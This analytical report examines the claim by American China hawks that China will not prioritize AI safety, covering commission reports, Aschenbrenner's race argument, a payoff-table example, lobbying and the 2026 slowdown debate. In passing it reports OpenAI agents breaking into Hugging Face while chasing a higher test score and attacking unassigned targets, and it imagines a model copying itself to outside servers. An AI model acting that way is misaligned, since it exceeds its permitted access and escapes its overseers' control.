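# The claim by American China hawks that China will not prioritize AI safety

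## What the claim says and who has made it

Since 2021, American commissions, technologists and politicians have argued that China will press ahead with advanced AI whatever the dangers, and that the United States therefore cannot safely slow down or rely on an agreement. Most of them are China hawks, who see China mainly as a dangerous rival and favour competing with it over accommodating it. By "China" they usually mean the ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP), although companies build most of the AI in question.

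In this report, AI safety means preventing catastrophic harm from AI, which could come from an accident, from misuse (such as using a model to help make a weapon) or from loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It does not include censorship. A government can tightly control what chatbots say about politics and still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so China's strict rules on speech do not settle whether it will prioritize AI safety.

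Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass any person at nearly all of it. Hawks worry about America's lead, the time by which its best AI is ahead of China's, because slowing down would shorten it.

### Four statements in one

People often state the claim in a single breath, but it has four parts, and someone can accept one and reject another:

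- China gives little weight to catastrophic risk from AI.
- China would not keep promises about AI safety.
- China would race towards more powerful AI whatever the United States did.
- The United States should therefore not slow down.

The concluding advice, that the United States should press on, depends mostly on whether China would race even if the United States slowed down. A government that cares little about catastrophe may still keep an agreement that inspectors can check, if breaking it would leave it worse off, and a government that fears catastrophe may race anyway because it expects its rival to. So even proof of how much Beijing cares would not settle whether the United States must press on or can safely stop. Whether China would race regardless is also the hardest part of the claim to observe, because it is a prediction about Beijing's response to a slowdown that Washington has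 never tried.

Some hawks, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in a 2024 essay, argue that nobody can spare time for safety when a rival is close behind. Others, including the analysts Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, base their case on China's political system and its record with disasters.

### The 2021 commission wrote about weapons

An early official version comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, chapter 4 of its final report, the commissioners set out four judgments:

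1. AI-enabled and autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, provided that a human commander or operator authorises their use and that their makers design and test them properly.
2. Existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that the United States fields such weapons safely and uses them lawfully.
3. There is "little evidence" that American competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The commission does not support a global ban.

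The commission used a harsher phrase when it argued against a ban in the draft it released in January 2021. It said a treaty would deny these weapons to the United States and its allies without restraining their adversaries, because Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones". *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, by the arms-control writer Klare (2021), quotes the phrase from that draft.

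These lines are about autonomous weapons. Hawks could easily cite them because they come close to two parts of the claim, that China gives safety little weight and that it would not keep its promises, but both lines are narrower than they look out of context. "Little evidence" of Chinese testing procedures describes what Americans knew, and they could have had just as little evidence if China's military tested carefully in secret. The remark about empty commitments concerned a ban on a class of weapons, and the commission said nobody could yet verify such a ban. The commissioners wanted the Departments of Defense and Energy to work on verification, which suggests they did not think Chinese promises were worthless under all conditions.

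In the same chapter, the commission also recommended that Washington press Russia and China to declare that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify such a declaration either, but thought it might still be stabilising, because a country that trusts its rivals not to build risky command systems has less reason to build one itself. They called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, though it is closer to what game theorists call an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even when it is sure the other will hold back, whereas the commission was describing countries that would be content to hold back if they could count on others to do the same. The commissioners said they were unsure whether Russia and China shared the American worry about the role of machines in nuclear launch.

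NSCAI reported that China had resisted a formal strategic dialogue for nearly a decade, but that evidence of Chinese interest in discussing military AI had grown over the previous year. The evidence was modest and consisted of Chinese experts taking an active part in several unofficial meetings with American experts on the safety of military AI. The commission wanted the US government to build on that interest to start an official dialogue, in which American officials would explain how unsafe systems could cause an escalation that neither side intended.

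The commission did want the United States to move faster. It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race argument. The commission's reason was that China might overtake the United States, which would apply even if Chinese engineers were as careful as American ones.

### Schmidt and the six-month pause

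In late March 2023, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak asked AI companies to stop developing their most complex systems for six months. Eric Schmidt disagreed, telling the Australian Financial Review that a pause "will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*).

This is the shortest form of the advice not to slow down, and it needs little support. If a pause binds American companies but not Chinese ones, the American lead shrinks, however careful Chinese laboratories are. Schmidt had to assume that China would not join the pause, but he offered no view on whether it cared about safety.

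In the same interview, he also said that the concerns about AI "could be understated", that large models behaved in ways nobody understood, and that companies might end up in a race to the bottom, releasing products "without knowing what we're doing". He wanted everybody to meet quickly to discuss guardrails, and he wanted the industry to write them because he thought too few people in government understood the technology. His position is hard to reconcile with itself, because he proposed talks to deal with a race to the bottom among companies but treated the same mechanism between countries, which hawks expect, as a reason not to pause. His objection to a pause came up again in the September 2026 debate over a slowdown.

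### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024, the commission's top recommendation, out of 32, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reported that the plan would have given leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear government contracts, and had the Pentagon assign the work a "DX" rating, which gives a programme first priority for resources.

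Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners and then an adviser to the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously. ThePrint carried the Reuters story.

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence behind that sentence on the day it came out. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The report does document a more general Chinese ambition to lead the world in AI, which falls short of trying to build AGI. Its technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), says Beijing has "aggressively designed, implemented, and funded programs to dominate technologies of the future", including AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The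 chapter describes the two countries as "neck and neck" overall, with the leader varying by technology. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quoted the "neck and neck" line.

Lovely also complained that the commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. More seriously, they defined AGI in a single sentence both as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains and as systems that would beat the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different thresholds, and it matters which one China is supposedly trying to reach.

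American warnings about Chinese AI have also been compared with the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American defence officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and was used to justify a large build-up, but new intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles to America's dozens. The comparison is a fair caution about what frightened officials will believe, but it is less helpful for working out whether China intends to build AGI, because spy satellites can count missiles and an intention is much harder to detect.

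Lovely's case also has limits. The main one, which Lovely acknowledged, is that a report could lack evidence of a Chinese race even if there is one. Lovely's counter-evidence included China's 2017 AI plan, whose target of a one-trillion-yuan industry by 2030 looked to Lovely like ordinary industrial growth. But the plan came out five years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders wanted by late 2024.

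The recommendation does not mention AI safety. The commissioners justified the project by the danger of coming second. At a hearing that Helberg co-chaired, however, they had heard testimony on how China governs AI from a witness from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank (*Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*). Helberg's sentence is about what China is doing now. It leaves open whether China would continue if the United States stopped, and a country may well be racing because its rival is.

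### The commissioners' defence

Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, answered some of this when they spoke to Axios in February 2025. Kuiken, who had proposed the project, said he had warned his colleagues that China's progress could surprise them at any moment, and that they should not wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. Asked about Washington's retreat from regulating AI, Schriver said it did not concern him at that point, and that complacency while China surged ahead would concern him more.

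This argument is better than Helberg's because it doesn't rest on a pretence of knowledge. Intelligence about a closed country arrives late, and a large programme takes years to build, so a planner who waits for proof may wait too long. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown how quickly the situation could change by releasing R1, a model strong enough to alarm Washington, in January 2025. But the argument covers only how capable China might be. It gives no grounds for thinking that China intends to race to AGI or would neglect safety along the way. And if officials assume the worst without waiting for intelligence, they have no obvious way to correct that assumption when it is wrong.

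Axios also asked about loss of control. Kuiken replied that he would rather the United States government had this capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". His reply addressed who should own AGI, but people who fear loss of control doubt that anybody would be able to control it. For them, an American system that no one can stop is not much better than a Chinese one.

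### Schmidt against the Manhattan Project

Opposition soon came from people with hawkish credentials. In March 2025 Schmidt published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. That January, Wang had taken out a full-page advertisement telling Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The paper's central objection, quoted by Nolan (2025) in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, was that a Manhattan Project wrongly assumes rivals will accept a permanent imbalance, or everyone's death, "rather than move to prevent it".

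Instead of the project, they proposed deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It is modeled on nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because it expects ruinous retaliation. A state holds back from an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. They also proposed efforts to keep dangerous AI from spreading, and continued competition short of an all-out push.

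This scheme requires only that China fear American superintelligence, be able to sabotage it, and expect the same treatment in return. China does not have to care about safety or keep a promise. The three authors could therefore still think as badly of the CCP as any hawk does while rejecting the conclusion that the United States should race as hard as it can. They did not call for a halt, though, and the paper does not retract what Schmidt had said about the pause.

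Schmidt moved further that September, when he said that China was applying AI widely, which was different from what he had thought it was doing. Others who follow Chinese policy had reached much the same view. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to the House committee on competition with the CCP, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers were not aiming at AGI and wanted AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. If that is right, it undercuts Helberg's sentence. It weakens the rest of the claim less, because a government uninterested in AGI can still be careless about safety.

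### What the commission asked for next

The USCC's emphasis has shifted since 2024. Its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) lists ten of its 28 recommendations as the most important, and none of the nine published in full calls for an AGI project. The tenth, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so its content is not public. On AI chips, the commissioners wanted to replace sales to China with rented cloud access that American authorities could monitor and cut off.

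The commission kept Kuiken's way of reasoning in the section on quantum computing, where it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build machines that could break today's encryption and thinks China is likely hiding its best work. The commission was more candid here than Helberg was about AGI, because it called its claim a presumption.

In March 2026 a USCC working group published *Two Loops*, a study of China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The study repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on industrial competition. Cheap open models spread through Chinese factories and generate industrial data there, and the staff warned that this could give China an advantage that controls on computing power would not prevent. This is a serious competitive worry, and it is close to what Schmidt had come to think.

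Schriver and Kuiken, by then chair and vice chair, led a delegation to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in July, the commission's first official visit since 2019, and discussed AI among other subjects. According to USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), they could not get many of the meetings they wanted, including with some leading technology companies, and Kuiken called that "itself a data point". The difficulty in getting meetings is evidence about openness, but it would be a stretch to read it as evidence about safety.

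USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) followed on 18 November, with a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarised the main proposals on AI. The commissioners wanted independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models, and time-limited permission to use them, wherever critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data was involved. They also wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not reduce American supply. The summary mentions no AGI project. The commission's published priorities have moved from winning a race to AGI towards managing Chinese models and American chips, though this does not amount to a retraction.

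### The argument in the White House and in lobbying

By 2025 the advice not to slow down had become government policy. On his first day in office Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended the decision by saying the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Transformer reports that the new administration was divided over AGI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology. An official can therefore refuse to slow down without believing in a race to AGI. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026 and called for international cooperation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the real threat to AI safety was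 letting any other nation set the global standard. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

Technology companies had been using the argument long before. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI was already asking for billions of dollars of public money in 2017, telling American intelligence officials that China had its own "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website on which it warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funded a group that ran similar advertisements in 2025. OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan that year mentioned China more than 30 times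 and tied it to every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz then launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China win. Transformer, which collected these cases, has interests of its own, since its main funder concentrates on catastrophic risks, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The companies' argument may still be sound even if it is profitable, and some of the people making it surely believe it. But in these campaigns the lobbyists mostly asserted the conclusion without addressing how China treats safety, and companies have used the same rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America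 wins by selling its technology to the world.

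## The argument that any rival in a close race will neglect safety

The best-known argument for racing depends little on who the rival is. Leopold Aschenbrenner made it in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on how he expected AGI to arrive and what the American government should do about it. He argued that two governments in a close race to superintelligence will both abandon caution, because each will fear what happens if the other gets there first. China is part of the argument mainly because he expected it to be close behind.

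### How Aschenbrenner gets there

He starts with military power. Superintelligence would mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, and he expects them to make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed an army of similar size in a hundred-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leader find and disable its rival's nuclear weapons. A lead of a few months might be sufficient if progress is fast enough.

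He then predicted that as AI revenues exploded and AI started to automate software engineering, Chinese leaders would see what falling behind would mean for their national power and would mobilise. He thought they could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. He expected the largest training clusters to run short of electricity before they ran short of chips, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Chinese chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, but he argued that a determined government could afford the difference. He also held that better algorithms accounted for at least half of AI progress, and that American laboratories guarded theirs so badly that Chinese spies could steal them, or steal a finished model.

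Aschenbrenner calls it "fanciful" to hope that once Beijing grasps how powerful AI will be, it will also grasp the danger and sign a treaty. He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean never catching up. Each side would be tempted to "break out" of a treaty by racing ahead in secret, and each would suspect the other of planning to.

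Aschenbrenner addresses an apparent counterexample, nuclear arms control, in a footnote. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts, but both kept thousands of warheads. A side that cheated and built more would have gained very little, since the other could still destroy it. If both had gone down to zero, the first to rebuild a small arsenal could have threatened the other without fear of nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner thinks AI resembles disarmament to zero, because a side that cheated and gained a lead of a few months would have a decisive advantage.

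This is why he cares so much about the size of the lead. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that could follow once AI does the work of improving AI. During one, developers might need to stop for perhaps six months to make sure they can control what they have built. A country with a two-year lead could do that and still be a year and a half ahead, but a country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would not stop. He writes that a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all for safety".

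His solution is for the United States to get far enough ahead that it will clearly win, and then offer China a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, because it would have no better option.

The essay does not establish that China is indifferent to safety, though some people cite it as evidence. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP," Aschenbrenner writes. He allows that Beijing might decide that AI threatens the Party and "impose stifling regulation", though he would not count on it. He wants Americans to assume an all-out Chinese effort for planning purposes, much as Kuiken did when he defended the Manhattan Project recommendation. He lists the CCP's repression at length to explain why its victory would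 be terrible, not to show that it would neglect safety.

### Breakout and the deal

Aschenbrenner's claim that breakout is easy fits badly with his own forecast that the largest cluster would need 100 gigawatts of power, because nobody could build that in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, under which inspectors would track AI chips to verify compliance. The paper considers the treaty technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concedes that the political will is missing and that new development methods could weaken it. The second concession is serious because, if algorithms keep improving, a cheat would need less hardware every year and become harder to catch. Breakout would then be difficult today but easier later, which is as much a reason to negotiate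 early as a reason not to negotiate.

A worse problem with the deal is that the United States has tried something like it. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered the Soviet Union international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The plan failed because the Soviets would not give up building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Aschenbrenner points instead to the nuclear non-proliferation regime as the path that worked. But the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, when the Soviets already had thousands of warheads, so it is a poor precedent for a deal that the winner of a race offers to the loser.

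China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could by then disarm it, so it might prefer to act sooner. Aschenbrenner himself worries about "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. In *The Race to What?*, the writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and give it a reason to move against Taiwan or attack the American AI effort.

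### A two-country example

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Two countries each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

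Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, which gives both countries −10 instead of their original payoffs. The expected payoff from racing alone is then 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*. The other entries follow in the same way.

| Illustrative payoff to one country | Its rival slows | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows | 3 | −10*p* |
| It races | 4 − 14*p* | 1 − 11*p* |

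When the risk *p* is above 1/14, or about 7%, a country does better to slow if its rival slows. But if the rival races, racing is still better at any risk below 100%. At a risk of 10%, a country whose rival slows gets 3 by slowing and 2.6 by racing, while one whose rival races gets −1 by slowing and −0.1 by racing. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, like the one NSCAI described for nuclear launch.

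At a 10% risk, slowing benefits a country only if it puts the chance of its rival slowing above about 69%. At a 20% risk, that threshold falls to 31%.

The argument therefore works only if China either thinks the risk is small or expects America to race. Aschenbrenner describes a China that is afraid of AI, so his version depends mostly on China expecting America to race, and that expectation can be self-fulfilling. Suppose Beijing privately puts the risk at 10% and the chance of an American slowdown at one in five, and so decides to race. To officials in Washington, this looks exactly as it would if Beijing did not care about safety at all. They take it as proof that Beijing doesn't care and race too, and Beijing concludes that it was right about the Americans.

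Some people who build AI think the danger exceeds the example's threshold, though that threshold is invented. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Smith wants China to be "properly scared" as well. That would help, but two governments that fear AI could still race if they do not trust each other.

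The example leaves out Aschenbrenner's claim that a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. If one racer brings a 10% risk and two bring more than about 18%, a country does better to slow even when its rival races, because the danger it would add by racing outweighs the value of winning. A hawk would answer that losing to the CCP is much worse than the 0 the example assigns it. If losing scores −5 instead, racing is again the better response to a rival that races, over a wide range of risks. Even at the original 10% risk, a country would then need to be about 93% sure that its rival would slow before slowing itself. Much of the disagreement between hawks and their critics is about how much danger a second racer adds and how bad losing would be.

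### The same logic in Washington

The two countries in the example are identical, and Aschenbrenner expects that the United States would also "almost certainly race, no holds barred" if its lead were only two months. If the argument shows that China will neglect safety, it shows the same of the United States, so it cannot prove that China is the more reckless of the two.

Hawks can accept this argument and still want America to win. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could use obedient machines to police a country, so that no coup or uprising could ever succeed. That is a good reason to care who wins, but it doesn't affect how careful either side would be during the race.

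Competition among American companies also creates pressure not to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that "each company—and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described American laboratories in the same terms.

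The Axios article also contains a little evidence against the argument. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, and competitors were close behind at the time. A serious enough incident can evidently make a company pause during a race, but one company's pause after one incident is much less than a slowdown between two governments.

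### Talking a race into existence

Some critics think hawks help bring about the race they warn of. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes this objection to Dario Amodei, using the idea of the security dilemma from international relations. In a security dilemma, one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another, which then arms itself in response.

Other critics have made a more elaborate version of this argument against Aschenbrenner. They draw on the study of securitisation, the process by which people come to accept that something threatens their survival and so warrants extraordinary measures. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten possible threats to all of humanity, from atomic weapons to the ozone hole. He argued that great powers failed to deal with such threats when they put national survival ahead of humanity's. The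 critics see the same priority in Aschenbrenner, who wants to protect America and the free world and names China as the danger. They add that the race he describes would need enormous public spending, which governments would approve only if someone first persuaded them that they were in a race.

They also doubt that Washington would ever use its lead to work on safety. Officials who believe they are in a race for survival rarely feel far enough ahead to slow down. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and American officials later feared a missile gap with the Soviet Union that did not exist. This seems the most damaging part of the critique, since Aschenbrenner's whole plan depends on a government that races as fast as it can and then stops at the right moment to be careful.

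The historical part is less convincing. Countries that already distrust each other are more likely both to think in national terms and to fail at cooperation, so the way leaders talk may be a symptom of the rivalry. Sears lists the control of biological weapons as a partial success, but the Soviet Union secretly violated the 1972 ban for years, which a hawk would call breakout.

### What safety costs and how long the lead is

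People also cite the race with China to oppose modest safety rules, as lobbyists did with California's SB 1047. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of such rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). The main bills under discussion would have required the biggest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties. He put the testing at $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expected it to cost to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delays and complexity would bring the total closer to 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

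America had about ten times as much computing power as China, which Alexander took to be worth one to two years. A 2% rise in costs would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold, which by his conversion is a loss of three to six days. Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead, because securing a model against escape also makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal. He noted that people in China are also arguing over whether they can prioritize safety without losing to America.

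This is a good answer to the lobbyists but a much weaker one to Aschenbrenner. Alexander concedes that ten rules costing 10% each might tip a close race, and by his conversion they would use up five to ten months. He also measures the cost of safety in money, whereas a slowdown takes time. Even if the tests cost little, a developer that has to hold a model back for six months loses those months.

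The length of the lead therefore matters, and it depends on what one measures. Alexander's estimate of one to two years was based on computing power in late 2025. Comparing models gives a shorter lead, because by late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were some months behind the best American ones. That comparison may understate the gap, since American laboratories have stronger models they have not released. Even so, the United States probably does not have the two years Aschenbrenner wanted, and a six-month delay could use up most of the lead it has. Calendar time may also be a poor guide, because in an intelligence explosion a few months could bring as much progress as years do now.

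Chip sales affect the lead far more than safety rules do. Alexander cites projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. America would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, about 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the US government allowed the sales that Nvidia was lobbying for. He found it odd that David Sacks opposed safety regulation for the sake of the race while working to loosen the controls on chips. Hawks who want to keep those controls have a stronger case. One of them is Anthropic, which has written that democracies largely need to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power.

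### The slowdown debate of September 2026

Dario Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in an earlier essay, because authoritarian countries would keep going. On 12 September 2026 he changed his mind about slowing, though much less about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Altman and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown.

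Amodei's position on China was close to Aschenbrenner's. According to Bauschard, who quotes the passage, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. He also made part of the hawks' claim, writing that projects associated with the CCP "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment means getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend. Bauschard replied that Amodei's case about the danger of a Chinese lead was "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei's description of US companies as careful is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, in which he describes OpenAI's agents attacking targets that nobody had given them and admits to similar, milder incidents at Anthropic.

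Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research. If democracies lead by only some months, they cannot get that time by themselves. They need either a longer lead or a China that slows down too, and Amodei asked for both, urging Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chip-making equipment while it looked for ways to coordinate. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry took the essay as confirmation that Washington wants to dominate AI, and that the policy commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiang's description of the plan was accurate, and an offer to slow down together is much less attractive to Beijing when it comes with measures to keep China behind. We can't tell from this reaction how China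 would answer an offer without the chip controls. The plan also came from a chief executive, and no government had made an offer.

Donald Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*) and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and said the United States must keep its lead over China (CNA, 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*). Schmidt had made the same objection to the 2023 pause, but Trump did not share Schmidt's worries about the technology. In terms of the two-country example, Trump was publicly saying that the risk is small and that America will race, so a Chinese official who feared AI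 would have had little reason to expect restraint from Washington.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already set out a position closer to Aschenbrenner's deal. In May he said it was "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because America was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, in a report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (*US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*, 2026). Amodei cited Bessent with approval on the danger of a Chinese lead. Bessent may be right about why Beijing wanted talks, but a government that was simply worried about AI would have wanted them too.

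Most outside experts doubted that a slowdown could survive the competition. Those interviewed by Forlini (2026) for *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* did not expect the two presidents to agree to one when they met the following week. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the industry's competing incentives alone could prevent a slowdown. European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*), although Amodei had not proposed a halt.

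The more hopeful experts proposed smaller steps. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, saw no prospect of a treaty but urged both governments to use their September talks on AI to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. IFP recommended that they use the talks to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. If the two-country example is even roughly accurate, verification is the right place to start, because it gives each side reason to trust the other without asking either to slow down first.

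In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei welcomed a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents and still wanted coordination with China alongside export controls. But he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

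## The argument from China's political system and disaster record

The second main argument for the hawks' claim is that a one-party state that forces technology forward and hides its accidents will handle AI dangerously, however close its race with the United States is. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the fullest case for it in their 2023 Foreign Affairs article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*.

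Drexel and Kelley worried more about accidents than superintelligence. They pointed to the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of share value, and to NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine that spread to computers around the world. They expected AI to cause more such accidents everywhere, but thought the danger "most severe in China".

### How concealment makes accidents worse

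Drexel and Kelley begin their explanation with Beijing's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. They argue that a country trying to overtake a rival usually accepts more risk than the rival does.

Officials risk their careers if they report that something has gone wrong, so they tend to keep quiet. In the 1990s at least a million Chinese people caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials suppressed the evidence for years. Many of those officials were promoted even after the cover-up became public.

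Censorship keeps the public from learning from disasters. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage. Drexel and Kelley call the result "disaster amnesia". They think it helps explain why nearly four in five Chinese respondents to a 2022 survey said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

Finally, Chinese journalists and campaigners can rarely force the government to correct its mistakes. In the United States, news coverage of the 2023 derailment of a train carrying chemicals in Ohio pushed legislators to work on new safety rules. Kelley said in Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection.

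Suppose an engineer at a Chinese laboratory notices a model trying to copy itself onto outside servers. The engineer's manager, who has promised the city government a launch next month, says nothing. Other laboratories train similar models without knowing what to look for, and no reporter investigates. The same thing could happen at an American company, but the engineer there could go to a newspaper.

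### The cases

Chernobyl is the model for this argument. In 1986, a badly designed reactor and a series of operators' mistakes released 400 times as much radioactive material as the Hiroshima bomb. The disaster supports the argument on one point, since the reactor's designers knew about its flaw and the operators did not. But one Soviet disaster cannot show that authoritarian states have more disasters than democracies. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in India, a democracy.

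During Mao's Great Leap Forward, officials hid the first signs that his farm and steel policies were failing, and about 30 million people starved between 1959 and 1961. The famine shows how deadly concealment can be, but it is weaker evidence about how today's government would respond to a laboratory accident, because it was caused by a national policy and few people dared to tell Mao that the policy was failing.

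In 1996, during a rush to win commercial satellite launches, a Chinese rocket crashed into a town and killed an unknown number of people. The commercial pressure and immature technology make this case closer to AI. But hiding a fault in an AI model could do more harm, because the model can fail unnoticed on thousands of computers at once, while a rocket crash is visible and happens in one place.

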